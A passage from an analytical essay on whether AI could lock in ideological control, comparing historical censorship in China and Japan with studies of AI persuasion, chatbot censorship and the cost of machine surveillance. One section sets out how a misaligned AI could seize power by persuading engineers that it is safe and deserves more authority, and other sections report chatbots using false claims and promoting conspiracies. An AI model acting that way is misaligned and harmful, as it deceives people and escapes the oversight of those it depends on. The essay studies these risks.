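| Hidden copies and memory | Chinese scholars hid or recited the *Songs*, Japanese villagers recited Christian prayers, and more than half of the titles the Qing banned survive | None of the four | Partly. Searches would miss less, but paper and memory are hard to search |
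| Officials who looked away | Japanese magistrates acquitted Christian farmers, and Qing officials ignored private histories | A mild form of internal rebellion | Mostly, if the AI staff stay loyal |
| Successors who reversed policy | Emperor Hui repealed the Qin ban, the Meiji government dropped the ban on Christianity, and Qianlong recalled his father's book | Ageing and death, or rebellion | Partly. Stored values need no heir, but some ruler must choose to be bound by them |
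| Pressure from abroad | Treaties let French priests into Nagasaki, and treaty ports sheltered Chinese publishers | Foreign intervention | Not unless one power dominates the world |
| Armed revolt | Rebels brought down the Qin and the Qing | Internal rebellion | Mostly, if machines replace soldiers and police |

The table omits technological and social change because such change weakened both state orthodoxy and dissent. It helped to end the Confucian examinations in 1905, when the Qing government wanted modern schools, but it also emptied the hidden Christian villages that had survived two centuries of persecution.

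The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways before old age removes them, so a ruler who didn't age would gain little unless he could also keep his generals from overthrowing him.

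The officials who looked away are harder to interpret than the table suggests. The magistrates who released about 5,200 Christians on Amakusa already knew who they were, so more information would not have led to a harsher result. They were lenient partly because punishing whole villages would have meant losing taxpayers. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites have always depended on other people's labour, but that a country's wealth and military strength would no longer depend on its population if AI and robots did the work and the fighting. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. If it happened, a ruler could punish 5,200 dissenters without losing wealth or military strength.

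### Searching for the last copy

AI could also change the odds that a banned book survives. By the formula 1 − *p*ⁿ, a book with 100 copies had a 99.4 percent chance when officials destroyed each copy with a probability *p* of 0.95. Suppose that AI systems read every file, letter and scanned page and raise *p* to 0.9999:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

The chance of survival falls to about 1 percent. No government could have searched that thoroughly by hand, but one might be as thorough by repeating the search. Three searches that each find 95 percent of the remaining copies would together miss only about one copy in eight thousand, which is a similar rate.

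Repeated searches work that well only if each is as likely as the last to find a given copy. A book hidden in a wall that escapes the first search will probably escape the next two, much as Japanese Christians who could bear to step on a Christian image once could do it every year. Making more copies also helps, and files are easy to copy. With 10,000 copies and the same *p*, the chance that at least one survives is about 63 percent. But files on networked computers are also the easiest to find. If two or three companies store most of them, one order could delete thousands of copies, so a banned book might again be safest printed out or learned by heart.

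### Holding power a little longer each time

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill describes a dominant power that trains an AGI to understand a constitution, gives it control of the police and army, and stores copies of it in several places. The power periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not strayed, as if Americans could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever they disagreed about what their constitution meant. He also imagines Stalin training an AI on his own personality in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

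No government could build all this at once, and MacAskill argues that none would have to. A world government might secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. A small calculation shows when it works. Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and that the risk halves in each later one, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The chance that it never loses power is

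0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the government's risk of falling stays at 10 percent in every period, it has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods and will certainly fall eventually. To have a chance of lasting permanently, it has to reduce that risk quickly.

The Tokugawa did something similar for a while. Each step from the 1614 ban on Christianity to the standard register of 1671 made the next one easier. After that, their control over religion hardly grew, and it depended on a shogunate that foreign ships and rebellious domains could still bring down.

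Permanent control may not require surveillance. MacAskill thinks that after AGI most new beings will probably be artificial, that people will choose these beings' preferences, and that people may one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects would then support him because somebody had designed them to. In Kuran's terms, earlier governments could push a person's public preference towards the official position but had little direct power over her private one. A ruler who could set private preferences would have no hidden dissent to fear.

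MacAskill doesn't claim that any of this is certain. His personal judgement is that the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate isn't the probability of a dictatorship. In the Forethought summary *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that AI progress starts to accelerate explosively within ten years at more than one in three. If it does, he expects lock-in technologies to arrive in quick succession.

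### A ruler who uses AI and an AI that rules

These writers mostly describe people who use AI to fix their own values in place. A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could also take power for itself. Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails while companies keep building more capable systems, this outcome is more likely than ordinary human politics.

The Qin needed farmers and soldiers, the Tokugawa needed taxpayers, and the Qing needed scholars to staff their offices, so each had practical reasons to care what its subjects said to one another. An AI that ran its own power stations, factories and weapons would not need people for these purposes. It might let them believe and print whatever they liked, since nothing they said could threaten it. That freedom would be worth little, because the AI would also have no practical reason to keep them fed.

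A human ruler with a loyal AI staff would be almost as independent. Finnveden and colleagues think that he would have little or no need to control ideas, except perhaps those that could unsettle his AI systems or help someone build dangerous weapons. He might still want to control others. They suggest that an institution could preserve goals such as reverence for a particular religion, and a ruler who sincerely held that religion might enforce it even when disbelief was harmless. Some past rulers would probably have done so, but Hideyoshi probably would not have, since he left commoners free to choose Christianity while he worried about baptised lords.

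Belief therefore matters most before power is secure, when a would-be ruler or a misaligned AI still depends on engineers to build the machines, officials to approve them and soldiers to follow orders. The would-be ruler may want these people to accept a whole ideology. The AI could succeed if they believed only that it is safe and should have more authority, and it would not need to convince everyone. If many engineers privately doubted the system but each thought the others trusted it, they might all stay silent, as Kuran's villagers did. AI's own power to persuade or censor would matter at this stage.

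The two cases can also merge. A ruler who gets all his information and advice from AI systems may believe he is in charge long after he has stopped making the decisions.

### Objections and replies

The AI staff may not stay loyal. A majority vote among a thousand copies of one AI removes random errors, but if all the copies share a flaw from their training, they will vote the wrong way together. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could use copies with different experiences, examine their internal workings and block any input that caused trouble. They think it more likely than not that these measures would practically eliminate drift. Nobody has tried the measures on systems as capable as the ones they describe, and testers can't recreate every situation that a government will face over a million years. If the systems became disloyal while they were running the army, normal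 politics would not return.

One objection is that rival states may persist. The philosopher Schliesser tells his students that the era of the Hundred Schools is also called the Warring States period. The thinkers flourished while no single state controlled China, so anyone who wants many schools of thought should ask which institutions prevent empires. He thinks MacAskill neglects this and treats technology as the cause of lock-in, although writing, for example, greatly increased the variety of ideas. He also notes that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes agreement among most of the great powers, which he considers utopian while climate change is straining them.

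Lock-in might come through conquest instead of agreement, just as the Qin united China by force. MacAskill expects that during an explosive acceleration in AI, a small lead could become a decisive one, letting a single country or alliance dominate the rest. He adds that a country could lock in its own values at home, or two rivals could sign a treaty that AI systems in both countries would enforce. Several locked-in powers could also coexist if defence became much easier than attack.

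Schliesser's point still has force because competition would remove the most reliable protection against drift. An institution that rules the world can stop learning, but one with rivals would have to keep learning or fall behind, so it would face a milder form of Caplan's dilemma. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep evolving under natural selection, and the summary doesn't answer this question.

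The economist Robin Hanson raised different doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that immortality does not produce stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and their values still change greatly. Software can last forever, but in practice it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality doesn't bring dominance either, since one can easily imagine immortals competing with each other. He concludes that the argument requires one AI to get far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he doubts will happen.

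Finnveden and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because their argument starts from an agreement among powers and doesn't depend on a sudden leap. They would also say that nations change because their members age, die and give in to social pressure, which a well-designed AI would not have to do. The point about software is harder to answer. Programs mostly stop working because the systems around them change, so an institution that wanted its AI to last would have to control those systems too, or keep updating the AI and risk changing its goals.

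Hanson worries more about MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill favours a long period of stability in which people could debate values before making any of them permanent, and he accepts that this means locking in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between societies is itself likely to lead to lock-in. Caplan made much the same point about using world government to prevent catastrophes. Neither shows that leaving societies to compete would be safer, and MacAskill fears that the most warlike ideology would then win.

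Lastly, three cases are a small sample, and not a random one. Historians know a good deal about the hidden Christians because many survived to meet Petitjean. A belief that a government wiped out completely might have left little or no trace, so famous attempts probably make control look weaker than it was. MacAskill cites an attempt that succeeded. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

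Studying more historical governments would not show whether AI could make ideological control permanent, because all of them relied on human officials who aged, took bribes and worried about their careers. People who expect AI to lock in an ideology already accept that such governments change. The cases are more useful for showing which weaknesses mattered. In both Japan and China, people who were supposed to enforce bans often had reasons not to.

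## Evidence on what AI systems can do to belief and to speech

In the argument for permanent control, AI systems change what people believe and check what they write, two jobs that human officials often did badly. Researchers have tested the first in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Evidence on the second comes from chatbots that already operate under government rules and from what it costs to have a machine read text.

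### Chatbots against champion debaters

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 6,923 people to hold nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of their four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

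The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Online workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points on average, canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. The AI systems, all from American companies, moved ratings by about 13 points.

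Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI systems sent nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than debaters who had just had eight hours of coaching. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

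The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat about it. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a non-political chat. Canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence. They may do better in person, where people can see and hear them.

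The Tokugawa shogunate did not have enough priests to argue its subjects out of Christianity, a shortage that a government with AI systems like these would not face.

### Opinions and actions

Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, by giving a name and an email address. There were two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total. In the second, people who had discussed the petition with a chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign at the end of the session than people who had chatted about something else.

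The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most petition signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition and the worst at getting people to sign it. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause before, and affected signing mostly among people who already had.

In Kuran's terms, a signature is a public preference, and the chatbots mainly persuaded people to show a preference they already held in private. Signing carries almost no risk in Britain, so the experiment provides little evidence about places where signing is dangerous. But a chatbot that can bring out existing sympathy would be as useful to dissidents as to a government, which gives a government a reason to control what chatbots will help with.

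### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and measured the participants' opinions but not their behaviour.

Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to, so that it could tailor its arguments as many people fear AI will, moved opinion by less than one additional point. Telling it to supply facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training for persuasion also helped. In one method, the model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on thousands of earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This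 raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI. If that is typical, a dominant power would find it hard to keep persuasive AI to itself, because its opponents could build their own on modest computers.

Checkers rated 81 percent of claims across all the conversations as accurate, but in the most persuasive settings nearly 30 percent were inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

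Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory. Both kinds of conversation changed belief substantially. People the AI had misled rated it as more informative than people it had corrected did. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, and the misleading conversations had little effect on what they wrote.

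Instructing the model to use only accurate information made the misleading conversations far less effective, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Both safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, so they would not protect people from a government that ran its own model. A later correction also reversed the false beliefs, but this requires someone who is free to offer it.

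### How long a changed mind stays changed

Most of the persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after the 2025 study's first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the 2026 experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations.

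These figures suggest that opinions do not fade at a constant rate. The AI kept about 14 percent of its effect after a median of ten months. At a constant rate *r* per month,

*r*¹⁰ = 0.14, so *r* ≈ 0.82

and 82 percent should have been left after one month, about twice what the earlier study found. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a quick loss in the first weeks and a small remainder that fades slowly. The remainder could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, given the usual margin of error.

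Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in opinions about policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over a few rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The researchers asked about intentions, such as whether people would join a protest, but did not observe what people did.

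In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan warned readers of *Science* that the study's public data contained stray rows from a coding error and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and the same reduction of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, though two months is a short time.

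New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a newer study of 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Chatbots weakened these beliefs soon after the events, when even investigators knew little. A government could use the same method to establish its own account of an event before anyone had investigated it.

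Nearly all this evidence comes from one or a few conversations, and a government could arrange many more. Researchers are only beginning to study repetition. For *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset, participants discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks. A simple calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose that a monthly conversation adds 13 points and that 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect just after each conversation would climb towards

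13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

and fall to about 9 before the next. Nobody knows whether conversations add up like this. People might get bored, or hear the same arguments each time and stop responding.

The experiments also took place in countries where people can read and say what they like. In the months before the follow-up, participants encountered other arguments and people who disagreed with the chatbot. This presumably caused some of the decay, so there might be less of it under a government that silenced opposing views, though no experiment has tested this.

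### Chatbots under state rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The company is responsible for complying, so it has to decide in advance what its chatbot should avoid. Its position resembles that of a Qing governor after the Wang Xihou case, because missing an offence could harm it far more than refusing a harmless question.

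Overall refusal rates don't show which subjects a model avoids. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested several models repeatedly between July and September 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese model used worldwide, refused about 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, less often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek stood out for the subjects it refused most, which included freedom of speech in China, the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. However, Chinese political subjects were also the most refused in the study's emulation of ChatGPT, so a refusal to discuss China doesn't always result from Chinese government influence.

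The later paper *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests that were identical except for the country they were about. Chinese models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse when the country was China. American models were 23 points more likely to do so, which again points to causes other than Chinese law. The test was in English, so it shows roughly what a foreign user of a Chinese model would get.

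The models deflected political requests or gave only qualified help in 23 percent of their replies in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Evasion may be a more effective kind of censorship than refusal, because a vague answer may leave a user thinking there is nothing more to know, while a flat refusal makes clear that something is off limits. The Yongzheng Emperor likewise feared that burning Lü Liuliang's works would only raise their reputation.

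The researchers also asked four Chinese models to label requests by how much they could help people act together. Three complied, and they nearly always labelled criticism as harmless in this respect when it called for no joint action. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused about 85 percent of items that combined China, politics and collective action, but never refused a matching non-political item. These models can therefore distinguish a complaint from a call to assemble, which is the ability a censor most needs in Kuran's model.

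*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports an example outside China, based on questions about political figures in several languages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, while most of the other models did not show such a clear pattern in their home language. Some of the refusals may not reflect censorship, since the count includes replies in which a model said it didn't know the person.

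These tests measure what chatbots withhold. None of them shows that users then believed something different, or that they didn't ask another chatbot.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence chatbots without regulating them. AI models learn to write from enormous collections of web pages, and many also look up pages while answering. A government that publishes a great deal, or prevents others from publishing, changes the pages available to them.

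*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. State media can make up a large share of the web data in languages with little text online, up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in northwest China. The collection also shows that Russia's English-language state media cover world affairs, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A chatbot that searches for English-language news about a third country is therefore more likely to find Russian coverage than Ukrainian.

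Hannah Waight and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* article, *State media control influences large language models*, that state-controlled media affects what models say. A government can have this effect without planning it. Like the Han court, it increases the number of copies of the texts it favours, and models learn from texts that appear often.

Some developers remove state propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the makers of a European model did this with Russian propaganda. Russian law punishes people who contradict the government on certain subjects, so most Russian-language pages on those subjects give a single view, which may not be what most Russians think. This kind of filtering limits state influence, but a government could easily use the same software to remove every page that disagreed with it before training a model.

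### The price of reading everything

Qing officials had to find suspicious books and then read them, and reading was slow. The Complete Library holds about 997 million characters. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and one Chinese character takes roughly one token. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, reading the whole Library once would cost

997 × $2 ≈ $2,000

The original project took about 3,800 scholars and copyists most of a decade. Even at ten times the assumed price, a reading would cost $20,000.

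The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because most of those 3,800 people were copying rather than judging. The Library also contains only books that the editors approved and chose to copy in full. Their catalogue describes thousands more that they did not copy, and they banned others, so inspecting everything would have cost more.

The figure also leaves out the cost of finding the books. A model can't read a history kept in a chest in a Fujian village until somebody finds it and scans the pages. For text on networked computers, this cost is almost zero, since whoever runs the computers already has the files.

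Someone then has to judge the doubtful passages. Suppose a model reads the Library in sections of 1,000 characters and wrongly flags one harmless section in a hundred. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms. An official who spent five minutes on each would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. A government that didn't mind punishing innocent people could skip this review, as the Qing sometimes did in effect.

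No reader, human or machine, could have predicted every offence, because the emperor decided only afterwards that some things were offences, as with Wang Xihou's dictionary. But a machine can reread everything whenever the ruler changes his mind. Done by machine, the Qianlong Emperor's 1787 review of the finished Library would have cost another $2,000.

AI can also read conversation for far less than the $88,000 a year that Finnveden and colleagues estimated for watching one person day and night. At the price above, reading the 20,000 tokens a person might speak and write each day would cost four cents, or about $15 a year. For a population of 200 million, roughly that of China under Qianlong, the total would be around $3 billion a year, before the cost of recording and transcribing speech. Many governments could afford that, although reading every word is only the first step in deciding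 whom to punish.

### Free access and unused news

Much of the hope that censorship will fail rests on people having access to competing sources. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked their reading, opinions and behaviour for 18 months. According to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*, 1,800 students took part.

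Chen and Yang found that giving students access to the uncensored internet made almost no difference by itself, because the students did not look for politically sensitive news. Students who also received temporary incentives to read it kept reading after the incentives ended, and their views changed. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from Stanford, reports that students with new access were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, more pessimistic about China's economy, and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad.

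The students passed little of this on to other people. Chen and Yang built a model from their results and concluded that China's censorship might survive even if many more citizens gained access to the uncensored internet. The experiment covered only students in Beijing, and people with less education or less interest in the outside world might have used that access even less. It also took place before chatbots were common.

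A chatbot could give people the encouragement they lack to look into a banned subject by mentioning it when they ask about something related. A chatbot under state rules could instead give a smooth answer that left them no reason to look further.

### What the evidence says about durability

The only evidence on the first of the four measures, whether forbidden texts survive, is the cost estimate. It makes thorough searches of networked files plausible but does not cover paper or memory, which preserved the Chinese *Songs* and the Japanese Christians' prayers.

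The refusal tests are relevant only to public dissent that people want a chatbot's help with. A better study would compare people who know that an AI is reading their messages with people who don't, to see whether the first group writes less freely. If this chilling effect were large, a government could deter dissent without paying to read most messages.

There is almost no evidence on whether beliefs pass to the next generation. The longest follow-up in the AI experiments was ten months. All the participants were adults who had agreed to take part, whereas past governments had their best results with children who had never heard any other view.

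The experiments so far suggest that AI persuasion would need constant renewal to last, because about six-sevenths of its effect disappeared within a year. State-shaped models might outlast the rules behind them. Someone who has downloaded a model keeps its refusals even if the government that required them falls, although a skilled user can retrain it. The longest-lasting change in these studies went against state control. Students in Beijing who were given an incentive to read blocked news kept reading it after the incentive ended.
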